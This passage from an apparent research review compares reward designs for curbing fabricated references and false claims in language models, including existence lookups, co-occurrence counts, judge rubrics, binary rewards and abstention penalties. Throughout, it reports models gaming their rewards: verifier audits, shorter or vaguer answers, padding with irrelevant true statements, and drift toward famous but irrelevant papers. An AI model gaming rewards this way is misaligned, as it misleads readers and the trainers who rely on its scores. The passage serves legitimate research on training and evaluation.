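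After training, the 160 answers contained about 450 fewer references with DOIs and 119 more verified references. If about a quarter of those 450 had named real papers under a wrong DOI, leaving out the DOIs would account for the entire increase. Goyal could easily test this by deleting the DOIs from both models' references and rerunning the check. Leaving out a wrong DOI still helps the reader, who would otherwise land on an unrelated paper, but it doesn't mean the model invents fewer papers.

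A "verified" reference can also contain errors. The verifier's scoring formula accepts a reference with the right title and entirely wrong authors if its year is within two years of the true one. Goyal does not report checking the 287 accepted references by hand. In a similar study of open models, Naboulsi checked 20 citations that a database lookup had accepted as real and found that only 12 were real.

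### Citing nothing would have scored higher

A reference that passes with probability p earns 1 × p − 2 × (1 − p) = 3p − 2 on average. An answer without references earns −1. Citing is therefore better only if

3p − 2 > −1, or p > 1/3

The term for uncited sentences raises this threshold slightly, to at most 37%. None of Goyal's 8B checkpoints came close, and neither did the smaller model, whose mean reward peaked at −1.70. Even the untrained 70B model would have done slightly better without references:

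| Model | References that pass | Reward for citing (3p − 2) | Reward for citing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 14.5% | −1.565 | −1 |
| 8B, step 750 | 23.3% | −1.301 | −1 |
| 70B, untrained | 31.5% | −1.055 | −1 |

Training raised the 8B model's mean reward by 0.26. Dropping all references at the start would have raised it by 0.56.

Goyal had set the −1 to stop the model from avoiding penalties by citing nothing, but the double weight on failed references undid this. If a failed reference loses L points and p is the chance that a reference passes, citing has the higher expected reward when p > (L − 1)/(L + 1). With L = 1 the threshold is zero, so apart from the small term for uncited sentences, the model could never gain by citing nothing. With L = 2 the threshold is one third, and with L = 3 it is one half.

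The model nevertheless kept citing between seven and eight references per answer. The most likely reason is that GRPO can only reinforce answers the model produces, and a model that starts with more than seven references per answer will rarely produce an answer without any. By step 750, it had written 3,000 answers in training. If one in 10,000 answers lacked references, there was only about a 26% chance that any of those 3,000 did.

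The model also had no gradual path to citing nothing. The reward depends on the share of references that pass, so if all eight references in a list are equally doubtful, cutting four of them doesn't change the reward on average, and the reward jumps only when the model removes the last one.

A shorter list earns more reward if the model keeps its best references, and some evidence suggests that these come first. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026), a study of several open models, reports that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and fell sharply after that. Suppose the first two each have a 40% chance of passing and the other six each have a 15% chance. The full list would earn about −1.36 on average, while the first two alone would earn −0.80, minus at most 0.1 for uncited sentences. The two-reference list would therefore score better than either the full list or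 no list. Goyal's model didn't learn to shorten its lists this way either, perhaps because earlier training had made long lists a habit. In a family of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Naboulsi found that the average number of citations per answer rose from 0.26 in the raw model to 1.37 after training on preferences.

In a longer run, the model might well learn to stop giving references. If three answers in a group contain only failed references and the fourth contains none, the rewards are about −2, −2, −2 and −1, and the answer without references gets an advantage of +1.73. Such answers then become more likely and are reinforced more often, until the model is in the inaction trap that Li and Shi describe. The model could escape this only by first getting more than a third of its references past the check, 10 percentage points above its best result. The run to step 1,479 shows no movement toward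 either outcome, with 7.72 references per answer and 79.7% of them failing.

A different prompt could cause this much sooner. When Naboulsi told 12 open models that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, 31.9% of their answers contained a citation, compared with 67.7% under a neutral prompt. If Goyal's training prompt included such a line, answers without references would probably appear from the first step, and the reward would favour them. But the reward would not teach the model to admit that it has no source, because a confident answer without references gets the same −1 as one that admits this.

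### The audit for reward hacking

Goyal looked for six signs that the model was gaming the verifier:

| Check | Untrained | Step 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all citations that went to the five most reused references | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Duplicate references within an answer | about 10% | about 10% |
| Citation markers that do not match the reference list | 0% | 0% |
| Sentences with four or more citations | 0 | 0 |
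| Average number of references in answers with a positive reward | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Answers at the bottom of the reward range, with every reference failing | 39% | 28% |

The first four rule out some obvious tricks, such as citing the same few real papers everywhere. Goyal considers the last two more decisive. Before training, the few answers with a positive reward earned it with short lists, while afterwards their lists were of normal length. But only about three of 160 answers (1.9%) had a positive reward before training and four (2.5%) after it, and averages over so few answers show very little. The share of answers whose references all fail dropped from 39% to 28%. This result is based on all 160 answers, so it is better evidence that the improvement reached the worst ones.

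The audit doesn't cover the missing DOIs. Goyal calls the verifier's signal "unspoofable" because a reference is either in an index or not. But if some real papers pass only because the model no longer adds a wrong DOI, the score rises even if the model cites the same papers.

*HERALD* (2026), a study of rewards for citing retrieved sources, recommends that audits separate the questions of whether the scoring program resists tricks, whether the model came across them in training, and whether the trained model uses them. A test on 47 references gives limited evidence on the first question. On the second, Goyal reports no search of the training answers for successful tricks. Goyal's six checks address the third.

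### Why training stopped helping

Both models scored best at step 750 and then slipped. Goyal tested and rejected two explanations for the decline. The first was that the model had become less cautious, but the 8B model used hedging phrases such as "may" and "suggests" about as often at the end of training (4.23 times per 1,000 characters) as at the start (4.18). This is weak evidence, since a model can hedge its medical claims and still invent references. The second was that the rewards within each group had become so similar that GRPO was amplifying noise, but their spread on the training questions grew from 0.28 to 0.49, and the share of groups with four equal rewards fell, from 10% to 2% for the 8B model.

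Goyal then offers three explanations without testing them. The model's outputs may have become less varied, leaving it fewer new references to try. Training may have made the model concentrate on references it already favoured and produce fewer of the rarer correct ones. Or small changes may have added up until they damaged the model's memory of real papers. Goyal finds the last most likely because it is the simplest, and argues that GRPO limits only the size of each update. But GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from a reference model also limits accumulated changes, so whether this explanation holds depends on the penalty's strength, which Goyal does not report.

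The decline may also be due to chance. The highest checkpoint score is probably partly luck, so the checkpoints after it tend to score lower. Goyal acknowledges that the decline is statistically mild, but argues that the peak is robust because it appeared in two models under two learning-rate schedules. The second run of each model continued from step 750 of the first, so there are only two independent peaks, both measured on the same 40 questions. Stopping at step 750 was sensible, but another run might peak at a different step.

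### Famous papers and the cannabidiol question

After training, the model's answers mentioned the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), one of the most prestigious medical journals, 89 times, up from 68. On a cancer question, the model cited landmark trials of immunotherapy. Of all 40 questions, it improved most on the one about irritable bowel syndrome. Its best answer there began with a real NEJM review, and five of nine references passed, compared with two of eight before training.

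Famous papers are the safer guess because models remember them better. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4.1 on computer science papers in which accuracy rose with a paper's citation count. Beyond about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that memories of papers on similar subjects can interfere with one another.

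Goyal's reward therefore encourages the model to move away from specialized sources. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of correctly recalling an obscure study that answers the question, and a 90% chance of recalling a famous paper that doesn't. Citing the obscure study earns 3 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.4 on average, while citing the famous paper earns +0.7. The reward doesn't depend on relevance, so the obscure study gets no credit for answering the question.

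One test question asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes. The untrained model cited "Effects of cannabidiol on liver enzymes in healthy volunteers", which fits the question exactly. The trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, which would have been of little use to a reader who wanted to know about the liver.

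The reward also fell the most on this question, which complicates the example. Moving to famous topics didn't help the model pass the existence check here, so the model may have carried over a habit that earned reward on other questions. It is also unclear how common such drift was, because Goyal did not measure relevance across the test set, and the increase in mentions of one journal is small next to more than 1,200 references. The model reused references no more often than before, which suggests that it had not adopted a few famous papers for every purpose. But the formula clearly creates an incentive to drift, and a longer run or a larger model would have more opportunity to follow it.

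### Better recall or safer guessing

Goyal sees the improvement as evidence that the reward draws real references out of the model's memory. In one sense this must be true, because the reward gives the model only a number for each answer, without titles or authors. Any real paper it cites after training must therefore come from what it had learned earlier. The model also can't have done well by repeating references that passed the check in training, because the training questions were about COVID-19 and the test covered other medical topics.

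The model may have learned to recall papers that it would previously have got wrong, or it may mostly be guessing more safely, by choosing easier papers and writing them in a form that passes more often. The cancer trials and the review of irritable bowel syndrome support better recall, since they are real and on the right subject. Most of the other evidence fits safer guessing at least as well, including the missing DOIs, the shift towards a famous journal and the cannabidiol answer. The two explanations overlap because models recall famous papers best. Separating them would require sampling many references from the model before this training, to see whether the same papers turn up, and asking doctors to rate the relevance of verified references from before and after it.

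The experiment gives little sign that the model learned to tell its good references from its bad ones. The number of failed references fell only from about 990 to about 945. If the model had learned this, it could have dropped the bad ones, and the number would have fallen much further.

Naboulsi's study suggests that a model of this size may contain the information it would need to tell fabricated citations from real ones. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B, which is built on the same Llama 3.1 8B, and tested it on 2,293 citations from questions it had not seen. The classifier picked out the fabricated citation from a pair of one fabricated and one real citation 88.6% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on citations, so the signal seems to be specific to them. Naboulsi warns that this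 doesn't show the model knows a citation is fake. The classifier used activations from the citation's own words, so the signal may appear only once the model has started writing the citation.

### Other training runs

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Goyal's experiment, and the most similar training runs differ from it in important ways. Naboulsi provides a rough comparison with ordinary training. Across three families of open models, including two built on Llama 3.1, the odds that an answer contained a fabricated citation were about 17 times the raw model's after preference training, and still about 17 times the raw model's after the final stage, which was RLVR in the two Llama families. RLVR by itself therefore doesn't seem to reduce made-up references, which makes it more likely that Goyal's improvement came from the citation reward. Naboulsi had argued that only changing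 the reward could show what drives fabrication. Goyal changed the reward but had no parallel run that rewarded long reference lists, so the experiment can't show that earlier rewards caused the fabrication.

In chemistry, Narayanan and colleagues trained ether0 on 67,252 retrosynthesis problems, far more questions than Goyal had, and accuracy rose significantly. Their reward combined the lookup with a test of the predicted product, so ether0 got no credit for real but useless ingredients, whereas Goyal's model gets full credit for citing a real but irrelevant paper. The result is encouraging for existence checks that come with a second test, but it doesn't show what the lookup contributed, because Narayanan and colleagues did not train a comparison model without it or count made-up ingredients before and after training. The earlier experiments don't show a lookup's effect either, because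 the shopping reports were all valid before training and the penalty in the measurement experiment tested only an item's form.

Other teams have trained models to cite with a search tool. *ATTRICITE* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage with its citation removed, searches for papers and must select one it has retrieved. The reward is all or nothing, depending on whether the model finds the paper originally cited. *ReCite* (2026) describes a system that searches only databases of real papers, so its developers treat invented references as a solved problem. They train the model to avoid citing real papers that do not support the claim, an error that Goyal's reward does not address.

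## Checking whether the claim is supported, not only whether the source exists

Trainers who hold the third view argue that checking for existence is the wrong test. A model can cite a real paper for a claim the paper doesn't support, as Goyal's model came close to doing with cannabidiol. It can also make a false claim in which every name is real. For example, "Seton Hall beat Michigan in the 1989 college basketball final" names two real teams and a real game, but Michigan won.

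Suppose a model writes that drug A halves the risk of stroke and attaches one of these references:

- an invented trial of drug A
- a real and famous paper about high blood pressure in children
- a real trial of drug A that found no effect on stroke

An existence check rejects the invented trial and accepts the other two. The verifier has to compare each claim with evidence to catch all three.

### Counting how often two things appear together

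Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, describe a cheap way to do this, called CorVer. It relies on the observation that two things connected by a true sentence usually appear near each other in other texts too. The verifier works in four steps:

1. Split the output, including the reasoning, into sentences.
2. Extract the subject, relation and object of each sentence with a small model of 0.5 billion parameters. "Michigan defeated Seton Hall" becomes Michigan, defeated, Seton Hall.
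3. Drop the relation and count the places in a fixed copy of Wikipedia where the words of the subject and object occur within about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each other.
4. Turn the count into a reward for the words of that sentence.

| Count | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A sentence with no usable pair gets 0. The model also gets 2 points if its final answer matches the gold answer and loses 1 if it doesn't, so the counts can never outweigh a correct answer. To test whether sentences with higher counts are more likely to be true, Fan and colleagues checked 700 sentences by hand. They found that 24% of sentences with a count of zero were true, compared with 81% of those with a count of 20 or more.

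In one of their examples, a model correctly answered that Philadelphia last won ice hockey's Stanley Cup in 1975, but added in its reasoning that a Philipp Mehldau was governor of Pennsylvania at the time. The governor was Milton Shapp. A reward based only on matching the gold answer would have reinforced the invented name along with the answer. But the count was zero, so the sentence lost 0.2 points.

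The same output gave the wrong date and game number for the deciding match against the Buffalo Sabres. That sentence earned +0.1 because the extractor reduced it to "the team" and "Buffalo Sabres", which occur together 16,484 times. The count would have been the same for any team. Dropping the relation causes a similar problem, since "Seton Hall defeated Michigan" gets the same count as the true sentence. When Fan and colleagues added the relation to the search for frequent pairs, accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell from 66.2% to 61.3%, perhaps because Wikipedia often words the same relation in different ways.

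Fan and colleagues trained six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and all six improved on all five sets of factual questions. For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, average accuracy was 30.3% before training, 32.6% after training with rewards for only the right answer and format, and 37.7% with the counts added. Most of the gain came from the counts, although each configuration ran only once. Raising the penalty for a count of zero from 0.2 to 0.5 points lowered accuracy on the trivia questions by 3.9 percentage points, which is unsurprising if about a quarter of the penalized sentences are true.

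CorVer also trains faster than the four competing methods. On two Qwen models, training took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer and 10 hours 1 minute with Li and Ng's method, in which a neural verifier compares each sentence with evidence. Average accuracy was 35.5% and 32.0%, respectively. Training with the four competing methods took 5.5 to 10.4 times as long as with CorVer, but these ratios compare whole training runs, and some of the competitors' times include waiting for judges on remote servers or generating a different number of outputs. The factor of 5.5 is the most informative because Li and Ng's method ran locally and generated as many outputs as CorVer.

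The evidence that the reasoning became more truthful is weaker. A separate program checked the claims in the smallest model's reasoning on 1,000 questions, and the share it found supported rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. The share rose only because the model made more supported claims, as the number of unsupported ones went from 251 to 255.

Counts in Wikipedia would help little with references, because Wikipedia doesn't mention most research papers. An obscure real paper and an invented one would both get a count of zero.

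### Judging whether the citation supports the claim

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches the web and the research literature in several rounds and then writes a long answer with citations. Each citation points to a snippet that a search tool returned. A program can therefore check whether the cited snippet is among the search results without consulting an outside register, but checking whether the snippet supports the sentence requires a judge.

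Two common measures of support are

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

citation recall = claims with a supporting citation / claims that need one

If an answer cites the three bad references for drug A and one good trial, three of its four citations exist, but its citation precision is only one in four. Recall is included because a model can get perfect precision with a single safe citation.

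DR Tulu's reward includes a component for citations that support relevant claims, next to components for format and for using the search tools. Most of the design, however, concerns a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question:

S = Σ (w_k × J_k) / Σ (positive w_k)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and J_k is a judge model's rating of how well the answer fits it, which can be 0, 0.5 or 1. If an answer fully meets a criterion with weight 2, half meets one with weight 1, and shows a fault with weight −1, its score is (2 + 0.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5.

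The rubric includes the faults because a model can game citation precision by copying retrieved passages word for word and citing each one. Every citation then supports its sentence, even if the passages don't answer the question. During training, a second model compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including some that penalize tricks like this. The program then drops criteria on which all the answers score the same, because group-relative training learns only from differences between scores.

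Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. On the benchmark for summarizing scientific literature, which also scores citations, its score rose from 72.3 to 88.3. These scores reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the citation reward contributed. The recipe also takes a lot of compute, with 27,000 GPU hours used in the final training run.

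### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give each answer a single verdict. They call their method Binary RAR, short for binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, a program searches the web for each question and stores up to ten pages. When the model answers, the program selects the eight most relevant passages, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, reads them together with the whole answer:

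r = 1 if the passages contradict nothing in the answer, and r = 0 otherwise

The 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that this reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B by 39.3% on long answers and by 54.4% on short ones. In the earlier version, the share of wrong claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Much of the drop in wrong short answers came from the model saying "I don't know", which earns the full point because it contradicts nothing.

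In biographies, Binary RAR's model reduced its average number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. It made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography, but still made about five. This is much better than the result for Goyal's model, which added verified references but kept nearly all of the failed ones.

The reward is all-or-nothing, which should leave a model that starts with about 21 wrong claims per biography almost nothing to learn from. Training probably worked because the verifier rejects an answer only when the stored passages contradict it. Some answers with errors therefore still earn the point, so the rewards within a group differ.

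Because of this leniency, an answer that cites an invented trial for a true claim will usually earn the full point. The retrieved passages will seldom contradict the reference, since there are no web pages stating that an invented trial doesn't exist. Chen, Asai and colleagues measured false claims in general and did not count invented sources.

### Why error-free answers should keep their proportions

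The conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also claims a theoretical advantage, which is that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely without changing the distribution of error-free ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why this should hold for any reward of 0 or 1. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from the original. If the model could take any form, the best solution would be

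p(y) = a(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here a(y) is the original model's probability of answer y, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every error-free answer has r = 1, so its original probability is multiplied by the same factor, e^(1/β). The ratio between the probabilities of any two error-free answers therefore does not change.

Suppose the original model gives a detailed correct answer 30% of the time, a vague correct one 10% of the time and a wrong one 60% of the time, and β is set so that a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's probability by 9 relative to a reward of 0. With a binary reward, the new probabilities are about 64%, 21% and 14%, so the detailed answer is still three times as likely as the vague one. Suppose instead that a graded score gives the vague answer 1 but the detailed one only 0.5, because a search failed to confirm half of its claims. The detailed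 answer's factor is then only 3, the square root of 9, and the two correct answers become equally likely. This would explain why graded scores push models towards vagueness and a binary reward doesn't.

Without the KL penalty, this protection disappears. A model that gives the same correct answer every time then gets as much reward as one that keeps its full variety. Dymetman adds that even the penalty may not be enough, because a real network can usually only approximate the ideal solution. When β is small, an approximation that is 98% valid but badly distorts the proportions scores better on the training objective than one that is 93% valid and nearly preserves them. If training is pushed far enough, the model collapses onto a few safe answers.

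Chen, Asai and colleagues did not reach the end point that the theory describes. They trained Qwen3-8B with β = 0.001, which makes the factor e^1000, so the model should almost never have given answers that the verifier rejects. Yet more than a third of the claims in its long answers were still wrong. The verifier missed some of these errors, but the team also stopped training early if a model lost more than 10% on any test of its general abilities. This stopping rule probably helped preserve those abilities.

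### Saying less, or saying something else

Most earlier work used graded scores. A common one, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each and has a model judge whether the results support it. The score is the share of supported claims.

A model can raise the share of its claims that are correct by leaving out the ones it is less sure of. Suppose it is 95% certain of 5 facts and 50% certain of another 20. If it gives all 25, about 59% will be right. Giving only the first 5 raises that to 95%, but the reader gets about 5 correct facts instead of 15. The model can also replace specific claims with general ones that are hard to get wrong.

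When Chen, Asai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with VeriScore as the reward, its answers became more general and included true but irrelevant statements. The share of wrong claims in long answers fell to 40.6%, nearly as low as with Binary RAR. But the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the helpfulness of answers, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. The model trained with Binary RAR scored 53.9.

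They also tried rewards between the two. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5 still made answers less helpful. Counting only contradicted claims as errors led the model to add true but barely relevant statements. When the Binary RAR verifier rated answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict, the model learned to write in the style that the verifier rated highly. So neither a binary reward nor judging the answer as a whole was enough on its own.

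Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met the same problem and kept the graded score. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney about whom it had few details, and followed this with many correct facts about immigration law. VeriScore rated the answer highly. Their remedy was a reward with three parts:

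R = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [better than the reference answer]

T is the number of claims in the answer and F the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first part is close to the share of supported claims, the second rewards detail, and the third adds μ if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. Answers in the wrong format get −1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights and tested it on six sets of questions:

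| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Share and comparison (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

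The second and third rows show good results for supported claims, but the win rate, based on GPT-4o's comparisons of the answers, shows that the model had filled them with true statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding detail made this worse. Comparing the answers with a reference answer fixed the problem and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose that version as their main model.

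When they rewarded only the share of supported claims, the number of claims per answer fell from about 46 to 40, but the model dropped unsupported claims and made more supported ones. The formula may have kept it from cutting its answers much further, because the 1 in the denominator lowers the reward for very short answers. An answer with a single supported claim and no others scores 0.5, while one with fifty scores 0.98.

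Binary RAR has no such protection. The earlier version of the paper reports that a model cheated by giving vaguer or shorter answers when β was too low, although the lay summary of the conference version states that models can't do this. Binary RAR strongly favours short answers. If each claim is 95% likely to be right, an answer with 30 claims is free of errors 21% of the time and one with 14 claims 49% of the time, whereas the expected share of correct claims is 95% in both. Only the KL penalty counters this. In Chen, Asai and colleagues' test, raising β from 0.001 to 0.003 kept the answers informative.

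Their comparison also seems to use VeriScore without a check for relevance. It shows that Binary RAR is better than a plain graded score, but not whether it is better than a graded score with that check.

### The case for staying with lookups

Those who prefer existence checks reply that deciding whether a source supports a claim takes judgment. A program can get a definite answer about whether a package exists by looking it up in the index, but checking whether a paper supports a sentence relies on a model's reading or on whatever evidence a search happened to find, and both reintroduce the errors that a lookup avoids.

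The experiments on support checks provide good evidence for this reply. Fan and colleagues show three false sentences that GPT-4o-mini accepted, including one that named Ella Fitzgerald's mother as Height Fitzgerald. A mechanical search caught all three because each had a count of zero. Fan and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected the factual error in an answer and found that a general quality judge raised its score by only 0.1 on a 10-point scale. Training on that judge's scores increased the share of wrong claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

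Support checks are also hard to evaluate, because the final test usually relies on the same kind of judgment as the training. Counting nonexistent package names avoids this problem. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and testing, but based both on VeriScore's procedure. Because of the cost, they didn't have people check the results, and they acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks.

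Checking support claim by claim is also slow. The original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds, but needed 32 high-end GPUs for the verifier alone. Binary RAR saves time by checking the whole answer at once.

This reply is strongest for package names and medical codes, where the list is nearly complete and an invented entry is harmful in itself. It is weaker for references, because a lookup avoids errors of judgment only by not judging support, so it can accept an irrelevant citation that doesn't help the reader. The measured gains also suggest that a model can learn a good deal from an imperfect support check, provided that something else in the reward keeps the answers relevant.

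### Which check catches which reference

The three references for the claim that drug A halves the risk of stroke fare as follows:

| Reference | Existence check | CorVer | Binary RAR | Judge that reads the cited source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented trial | Rejects | Ignores the reference | Tests only the claim | Has nothing to read |
| Famous paper on another subject | Accepts | Ignores the reference | Tests only the claim | Usually rejects |
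| Real trial that found no effect | Accepts | Ignores the reference | Tests only the claim | Rejects if it reads correctly |

CorVer counts how often drug A and stroke appear together, and that count doesn't depend on what the model cites. Binary RAR could reject all three answers if it retrieves a page saying that the drug doesn't prevent strokes. If the claim is true, or the retrieved pages don't mention it, all three will probably pass. Only a judge that reads the cited source tests whether the source supports the claim, and the misread trial is the hardest case for it. The trial paper is about drug A and stroke, so its wording matches the claim, and the judge has to detect that the result was negative. It can't do that from a snippet of the introduction alone.

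The invented trial gives such a judge no text to read, so the program needs a rule for missing sources. The natural solution is to run the lookup first and send the judge only references that exist. This saves computing time and lets the trainer set separate penalties. In the earlier group with one correct, one real but wrong and two fabricated rollouts, an existence penalty of 1 gave the real but wrong one an advantage of +0.30. If a judge catches it and the trainer gives it a reward of −0.5, its advantage falls to −0.15, while the fabricated ones get −0.76. It would still get a positive advantage in a group where all the other references were fabricated, and whenever the judge misreads a good source, the penalty falls on a correct citation.

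## Rewarding the model for admitting that it does not know

Existence checks and support checks deal with a bad name after the model has written it. Trainers who hold the fourth view want to remove the incentive to write it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. If they are right, the solution is to reward abstention more than a wrong guess. This requires no register of real names, so it also works in fields such as case law, where the registers have large gaps. The verifier still needs a gold answer for each question and a way to recognize an abstention, usually a fixed phrase.

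### How sure the model has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. A model that is right with probability p gets, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is more than the 0 for abstaining only if p is above one half. If a wrong answer costs λ points instead of 1, answering is better when

p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ/(1 + λ)

A trainer who wants answers only above a confidence threshold t can solve this for the penalty:

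λ = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (λ) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |

The top row is the gold-only reward, under which any guess is worth making. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, credit the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 for recognition systems that may reject an input.

GRPO can distort these thresholds because it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts abstain and one answers. The lone answer gets an advantage of +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 99. On average, the update therefore favours answering whenever p is above 0.5, even if the trainer set a penalty of 9 so that the model would answer only when p is above 0.9. The same happens in any group that contains only two of the three outcomes, so the size of the penalty affects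 the update only when right answers, wrong answers and abstentions occur in the same group. Bottman and Oblomkov left the division out of their training and warn that including it moves the threshold.

### Three levels of reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the plain version in *TruthRL*, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. They trained open models with GRPO on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each answer matched the gold answer. In half of the experiments, the models also received documents from a search.

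The main comparison was with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions. If a group of two rollouts contains a wrong answer and an "I don't know", the binary reward gives both −1, so there is no update. The three-level reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so the abstention becomes more likely.

Wei and colleagues also tried teaching abstention by imitation, using a method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the gold answer with "I don't know" when all 256 were wrong, and trained the model to copy the resulting answers. The table shows averages over the four test sets for Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents. Responses that were neither right nor wrong are abstentions.

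| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitating gold answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| GRPO, three levels | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. With the three-level reward, the model gave 7.8 percentage points fewer right answers and 28.9 points fewer wrong ones. If it had skipped questions at random, it would have lost slightly more right answers than wrong ones, so it must have been better than chance at skipping questions it would have got wrong. Without retrieved documents, the trade-off was even better, with wrong answers falling from 63.3% to 20.5% and right ones from 36.7% to 31.0%. On a set of CRAG questions that hardly any method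 could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time.

Wei and colleagues rank the methods by a truthfulness score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score equals the average of the three-level reward, so training on that reward had a built-in advantage. The separate shares are more informative than the score, but they don't show how many of the wrong answers named something that doesn't exist.

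### Why more elaborate rewards did not help

Wei and colleagues tried to improve on the three-level reward by giving a full point for abstaining on questions where all 256 sampled answers had been wrong. This lowered the average truthfulness score from 25.6 to 23.2. They give no firm explanation, but the formula suggests one. On a question that the model never gets right, a group contains only abstentions and wrong answers, so GRPO computes the same advantages whether an abstention earns 0 or 1. The bonus therefore has no effect unless the model has since learned the answer, and then it does harm, because the altered reward gives −1 to every answer to these questions, even a right one.

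They also had a judge rate the reasoning and combined its rating with the reward in three ways. On CRAG, the truthfulness score was 37.2 without the ratings and between 35.6 and 37.0 with them. These differences are too small to show that rating the reasoning does harm, but none of the three ways raised the score, so these results give no reason to add a second judgment to every rollout.

The choice of verifier mattered far more. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that required the exact wording of the gold answer, the model answered 3.6% of questions wrongly, answered almost none correctly, and abstained on the rest. The program had marked many right answers as wrong because of their wording. If a verifier rejects a share b of right answers, and the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns more expected reward than abstaining only when p(1 −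 b) is above one half. Once b reaches one half, even a model that is certain of the answer does at least as well by abstaining. Exact matching is much safer for medical codes and package names, which have one standard form, than for references, where it would probably train the model to abstain on almost every question.

### Stating a confidence

A single threshold doesn't suit every user. A student looking for reading suggestions can tolerate a few bad references, but a lawyer filing a brief can't. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to train one model that adapts to any threshold. In their first approach, they drew a threshold t at random for each training example, stated it in the prompt, and set the penalty for a wrong answer to t/(1 − t).

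This failed, because the model abstained about equally often regardless of the threshold in the prompt. It abstained too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the noise that random thresholds add to training. GRPO's scaling may also have contributed, since they used GRPO for this test. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a new method, RLEC, for getting models to follow thresholds stated in the prompt.

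Wu and colleagues had more success when the model stated its own confidence c next to each answer. A program can then compare c with the user's threshold and withhold the answer if c is lower. To find a reward for training, they averaged the three-level reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1, after rescaling it to keep every value between −1 and 1. The result is

R = 2c − c² for a right answer, and R = −c² for a wrong one

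If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence c, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c = q. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average if it states 70%, 0.40 if it states 100% and 0.33 if it states 30%. It does best by reporting its real chances, and it can still raise its reward by being right more often.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on mathematics problems and tested on harder ones and on SimpleQA's short factual questions. The ranking columns show how often the model stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 50%.

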